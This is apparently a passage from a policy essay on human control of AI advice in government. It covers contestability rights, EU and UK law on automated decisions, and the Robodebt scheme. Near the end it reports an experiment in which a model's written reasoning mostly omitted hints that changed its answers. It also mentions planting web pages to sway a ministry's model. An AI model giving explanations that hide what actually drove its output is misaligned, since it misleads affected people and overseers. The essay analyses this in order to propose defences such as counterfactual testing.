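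For many decisions, the pressure to act quickly is weak. A foreign power gains no advantage when a ministry takes an extra week to change a pension rule, and most laws take months anyway. Speed matters in cyber defence, financial trading and combat, but there people can often decide in advance what a system may do. Some warships have defensive guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because nobody could approve each shot in time, but the crew decides when to switch them on. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) suggests something similar for AI agents, which would have access only to the tools their task requires and would need explicit human approval to gain more. Rules set in advance work less well in situations that nobody foresaw, so such permissions should also expire.

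Companies that defer recklessly to AI can outgrow careful rivals for years, which weakens the argument, sometimes made by defenders of human control, that reckless companies will ruin themselves. Suppose 20 companies defer completely to AI and grow by 10% a year, but each has a 2% yearly chance of a ruinous mistake. More careful companies grow by 7% a year with no such risk. After ten years, about 16 of the reckless companies will probably still exist, each about a third larger than a careful one. Investors may look at those 16 and conclude that human approval was a waste of money.

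If all 20 companies use the same advisor, each still has an 18% chance of failing within ten years, but they all fail together. Only the careful companies would then be left to supply food, electricity or credit. Because this benefits society rather than the companies' shareholders, competition alone won't reward it. A regulator can require every company in an essential industry to keep human approval for its most dangerous decisions, so that careful companies are at no disadvantage to domestic competitors. Marchal and colleagues also propose that the public help set the maximum error rates at which AI may act on its own in fields such as medicine and law.

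No regulator can do this between rival states. They would need an agreement, and the 2024 nuclear statement is a modest precedent. It was probably the easiest case, since neither government gains much from letting a machine start a nuclear war. Cyberattacks and drone combat will be harder, because acting faster brings an immediate advantage and a rival could remove human approval through a software change that outsiders wouldn't see. The objection is strong in those areas, and the realistic aim may be to keep humans in charge of starting, widening and ending a conflict while machines handle much of the rest.

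Reserving decisions for humans protects best against manipulation, tampering and deliberate deception, provided that the person deciding can recognise the harmful action and has evidence from elsewhere. It reduces shared error only to the extent that people make different mistakes from their advisors and form their own view before seeing the advice. Losing access to AI does less damage where officials have kept making some decisions without it, because heavy reliance gradually erodes their ability to do so. In return, a society needs more staff and must accept slower decisions. Reviewers will also block many good actions for each bad one they stop, and decisions will be somewhat less accurate wherever the AI has become better than the people who can overrule it.

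## Rights and procedures for challenging AI advice

An official with the authority to refuse AI advice may never meet the people the advice affects. Those people often know what the AI got wrong, such as using someone else's medical record, and have the most reason to complain. Contestability depends on whether they can get their complaints heard and acted on.

### The power to challenge and the power to decide

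In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002), the political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that democracy needs a "contestatory" side as well as an electoral one. He notes that few people would call a country democratic if it held faultless elections but had no viable opposition or independent judiciary. He has also compared voters to authors and challengers to editors, who can send back a bad passage but don't get to write the book.

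An editor's power is weaker than a decision-maker's, so a society can give it to far more people. If everyone who received a benefit could veto a cut, no cut would happen, but a sound cut should survive if they can only make the office justify it to somebody independent. Pettit's underlying concern is domination, which means living at the mercy of someone who can interfere in your life as they please, even if they treat you well. An office that follows an AI advisor nobody can question has that power over people, even when the advice is good.

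Pettit (2024) lists ways to contest government and treats freedom of information, expression and association as a precondition for all of them. He also includes a citizenry that stands ready to protest, so a right can matter even when few people use it. Officials who expect a challenge may check AI advice more carefully, though only if they think a challenge could succeed.

Critics object that the courts and tribunals that hear challenges are mostly unelected and can frustrate what a majority voted for. This objection is strong when judges impose their own policy, but much weaker when they send a decision back because the office that made it can't explain it or got the facts wrong.

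### Six steps

Suppose a local council stops a woman's home care because an AI advisor summarised her file and recommended the cut. To get the decision changed, she needs six things to happen:

1. She learns that the council used AI advice.
2. She gets the reasons and the records, including the official's question and the advisor's answer. They show that the advisor relied on an assessment from before her stroke.
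3. The law gives her standing, meaning the right to bring a complaint, or lets somebody bring it for her.
4. Her complaint reaches a reviewer who doesn't rely on the same advisor. A reviewer who asks the same model to summarise the same file will probably read the same mistake.
5. Her care continues until the reviewer decides.
6. The reviewer restores her care, and the council looks for other people whose old assessments misled the advisor.

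If each of the six steps works for 90% of wronged people, independently of the others, 53% get through all six. At 70% per step, only 12% do. One weak step can make an otherwise good procedure fail most people. If only 10% of people learn about the AI advice and the other five steps each work 90% of the time, about 6% succeed. Making those five steps perfect would raise the figure only to 10%, while telling 90% of people about the advice would raise it to 53%.

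### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly agreed to it. Even then, people can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

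The word "solely" is a problem for anyone challenging AI advice, because the AI only advises and an organisation can always reply that a person made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, used a version of this defence after a lender received its negative report on a woman and refused her a loan. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its method, but called the details a trade secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

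In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a consumer's credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, had argued that only the bank made a decision. The judges rejected this because nobody would then have to explain the score: SCHUFA would not be the one deciding, and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had reached it.

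This is much better for challengers than the American government's "principal basis" test. The Court's reasoning should also cover a chatbot's recommendation about a person if officials nearly always follow it. But the ruling rests on a factual finding about how banks behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, and someone would have to establish that officials in each office follow the chatbot in the same way.

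A claimant can't show from a single file how much officials rely on the AI's advice, but an office could publish how often its officials depart from it. If they refuse 97% of the applications the AI recommends refusing and 4% of those it recommends granting, they clearly rely on it heavily. Officials who check good advice carefully would agree with it most of the time too, so a regulator should also ask how many errors deliberately planted in the advice they catch.

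### What counts as an explanation

The Court's next major ruling, which the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises, concerned an Austrian phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so she had reason to ask why she was refused.

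The Court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The Court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't replace that decision with a rule that always favours trade secrets.

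### The AI Act and the rewriting of the GDPR

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies to decisions that organisations base on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if the decision isn't solely automated. It covers most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, including those used in granting access to essential services. If such a decision significantly affects someone and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 doesn't give them a new hearing.

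It is not entirely clear when Article 86 takes effect. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but that its oversight duties were delayed, until December 2027 for listed uses, along with the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so it apparently already applies. But a company could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until the classification rules apply.

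Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when a listed system makes or helps to make a decision about them, is in the postponed chapter. Even if Article 86 already applies, people may therefore have a right to an explanation for more than a year before the Act requires organisations to tell them that such a system was involved.

The GDPR is also under revision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would have let companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed a draft from the national governments that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22 (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had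 agreed their final position on 21 October. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists many amendments in that position, but none to Article 22. Negotiations on the final law cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, so the Commission's version could still return.

### Britain's switch from prohibition to permission

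Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* allows most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation tells the people affected and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

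The British rights apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision, which is a better test than whether a human took part at all. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling, so a person could make an argument like the one that succeeded against SCHUFA. However, ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that declare certain kinds of involvement meaningful or not. If they define meaningful involvement too broadly, thousands of people could lose the right to challenge decisions at once.

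For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The rule therefore does not apply if an officer could object, even if the officer never does.

The table compares what the main provisions guarantee to an individual.

| Step | GDPR | UK law since February 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the AI | If the decision is solely automated, including scores that others follow closely | If no human was meaningfully involved | If a listed system decided or assisted, from December 2027 |
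| Reasons | How the person's data led to the result | Information about the decision | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Human review | Yes, by the same organisation | Yes, by the same organisation | No |
| Suspending the action | No | No | No |
| Correcting similar cases | No | No | No |

Courts and regulators can sometimes supply what is missing in the last two rows, but the claimant has to ask them separately. None of these provisions stops the human reviewer from consulting the advisor that made the original mistake.

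### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows why the last row matters. It used simple arithmetic rather than AI. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. The scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the year and demanded money back from anyone whose average looked too high.

A student might have earned nothing for 13 fortnights while correctly claiming benefits, then found a job and earned A$2,000 in each of the next 13. The scheme would have averaged her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, calculated that she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and sent her a bill. People billed this way had to prove the error themselves, often with payslips from years earlier. Before the scheme, staff would have checked with their employers.

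People who appealed could win. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department kept averaging and didn't appeal, though an appeal might have produced a binding precedent. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people who had received bills couldn't cite them. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero and argued that there was nothing left to decide. It conceded the legal point in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato.

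By then, according to the judge who approved a later settlement, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

An agency can have a strong financial incentive to settle appeals quietly. Suppose it sends 400,000 people unlawful bills for A$4,000 each, and 2% of them appeal. Cancelling every disputed bill costs the agency A$32 million, while losing a case that binds it in all the others costs A$1.6 billion. If it cancels only the disputed bills, the 8,000 people who appealed get everything they asked for, but the other 392,000 still have the bill.

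A tribunal should therefore be able to rule that a fault lies in the method rather than in one person's file. The agency would then have a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, either to appeal or to stop using the method and recheck other cases. It can estimate how many people to repay by checking a random sample of unappealed bills, but not by counting successful appeals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If 60 out of 200 sampled bills turn out to be wrong, the error rate is probably between 24% and 36%, or roughly 95,000 to 145,000 people out of 400,000.

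An AI advisor could cause the same kind of harm less visibly. Anyone who understood averaging could see its flaw, but a model that gives too much weight to old medical assessments might produce a different description of each case. A tribunal that heard ten such appeals might treat the errors as unrelated unless it could compare the records.

### Policy advice and the missing claimant

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people whose data an organisation processes, and Article 86 of the EU AI Act protects people subject to a decision. The woman who lost her home care has a decision to challenge. But if a minister asks an AI advisor how often to inspect bridges and then changes the national rule, the change involves no individual's file. Advice behind a policy can affect millions of people without giving any of them these rights.

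In March 2025 New Scientist published records of how Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had used ChatGPT. He had asked why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms like "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. The magazine had requested the records under freedom of information law after Kyle mentioned in an interview that he used the chatbot. His department refused to release his whole history, which mixed personal and official use, but agreed to a narrower request for the official part. The department said ChatGPT didn't replace the advice he got from officials.

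The questions were fairly harmless, but the case established that a minister's conversations with a chatbot can be public records. It also showed the limits of freedom of information. The magazine knew to ask only because Kyle had volunteered that he used ChatGPT. British departments can withhold material about policies they are still developing, which is when a challenge would be most useful. A reader who spotted an error in the answer about small businesses could write to a newspaper but had no procedure for making the department respond.

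Published advice logs would address the first problem. For each significant decision, a department would publish the question, the answer and what the minister did, along with the technical details that a forecasting record includes. Outsiders could then compare departments and notice shared errors that no single ministry would see, such as the same doubtful claim given to five ministries in nearly the same words. But officials who know that outsiders will read their questions may ask fewer, or ask on their own phones. A log should therefore cover advice that influenced a decision and leave out minor queries, such as requests to explain a word.

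Parliamentary committees can question a minister without showing that anyone was harmed, and can read confidential papers in private. They are well suited to asking why a ministry trusted a particular AI answer. But they have little time, they usually act after the decision, and the governing party often has a majority on them.

Another possibility is to let chosen organisations complain on the public's behalf. English courts sometimes allow campaign groups to challenge a government decision, but judges mainly decide whether it was lawful, and a minister can lawfully follow bad advice. The "super-complaint" in British consumer law is a more useful model. It allows a designated consumer body to report a market that seems to be harming consumers, and the competition regulator must publish a response within 90 days. Engineers' institutes or patients' groups could have a similar right to dispute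 the AI advice behind a policy. They would have to identify the error and supply evidence, and the ministry would have to respond publicly.

The super-complaint is the only one of the three that requires a reply on the substance of the complaint, but it depends on a log of the AI's advice, because nobody can identify an error in advice they haven't seen. A government with little money should set up the log first.

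### Delay and tactical challenges

Suspending every disputed action would encourage people to complain just to gain time. If one challenge in ten is right, automatic suspension does more good than harm only when carrying out a wrong action is more than nine times as harmful as delaying a sound one. Stopping someone's home care probably meets that test, but a small fine that the office can refund probably doesn't. When the dispute is about a policy, a company could use suspension to delay a safety rule for years, so it would be better to let the rule take effect while a reviewer examines the advice, unless the damage would be irreversible.

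AI also makes complaints easier to write. If a tribunal can hear 1,000 cases a month and receives 1,200, it will be 2,400 cases behind after a year, and a new claimant will wait about two and a half months for a hearing. Some of the extra complaints will come from people who had good cases all along but couldn't afford a lawyer, so a tribunal shouldn't treat them all as abuse. Grouping complaints with the same apparent cause saves time and can reveal a systemic error.

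The EU governments' position on the GDPR would address tactical use of requests for personal data by letting an organisation treat a request as excessive if it can demonstrate "an abusive intention", as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains. The law firm's example is one person who sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. This rule is reasonable, but it lets the organisation be the first to judge whether its own critics are being abusive. Many identical requests from different people should count as evidence of a common fault, as they would have under Robodebt.

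### Secrecy

Publishing AI advice can reveal a government's negotiating position or a patient's illness. It can also help attackers. A propagandist who learns from a log which model a ministry uses, and which websites the model cites, can work out where to plant false pages. The rule from the Dun & Bradstreet case partly solves this, since an independent judge can read the material and release only what the challenger needs. Publishing the advice later, as with sensitive forecasts, would be too late to change most decisions but would still let researchers find recurring errors.

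### Explanations that don't match the cause

A claimant who receives a fluent explanation may still not learn why the advisor answered as it did. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave language models exam questions that contained hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer because of a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. That model is now old, but the experiment shows that a model's account of its reasoning can omit what influenced it. Officials can make the problem worse by following the advice and then asking the same advisor to draft the reasons.

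Testing an AI advisor is a more reliable way to find out what influenced its advice than asking it to explain. The Court's suggestion about changing a person's data also works for language models, if the office has kept the version it used. Because answers vary, a reviewer could run the woman's file 20 times and find that the advisor recommends cutting her care in 18 runs. If it does so in only three runs after the reviewer removes the old assessment, then the assessment influenced the advice, regardless of the advisor's explanation.

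The test still requires someone to guess which facts to change. A file with 30 facts can be tested one fact at a time in 30 ways, but it has 435 possible pairs, and sometimes only a combination of changes affects the advice. Claimants can help because they usually know which parts of their file are wrong.

Rights to challenge protect best against shared errors that harm identifiable people, if a successful appeal leads the institution to correct other cases. They can also expose manipulation and tampering if the institution keeps records and lets outsiders compare them, though usually after some harm has occurred. They do not replace an advisor that is no longer available. They are weak against deliberate deception because the advisor may itself supply the misleading explanation, which an affected person can refute only with facts from elsewhere. To provide these rights, a society has to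 pay for tribunals and record-keeping, accept delays and some tactical complaints, give up part of the privacy in which officials now ask for advice, and sometimes repay hundreds of thousands of people at once.
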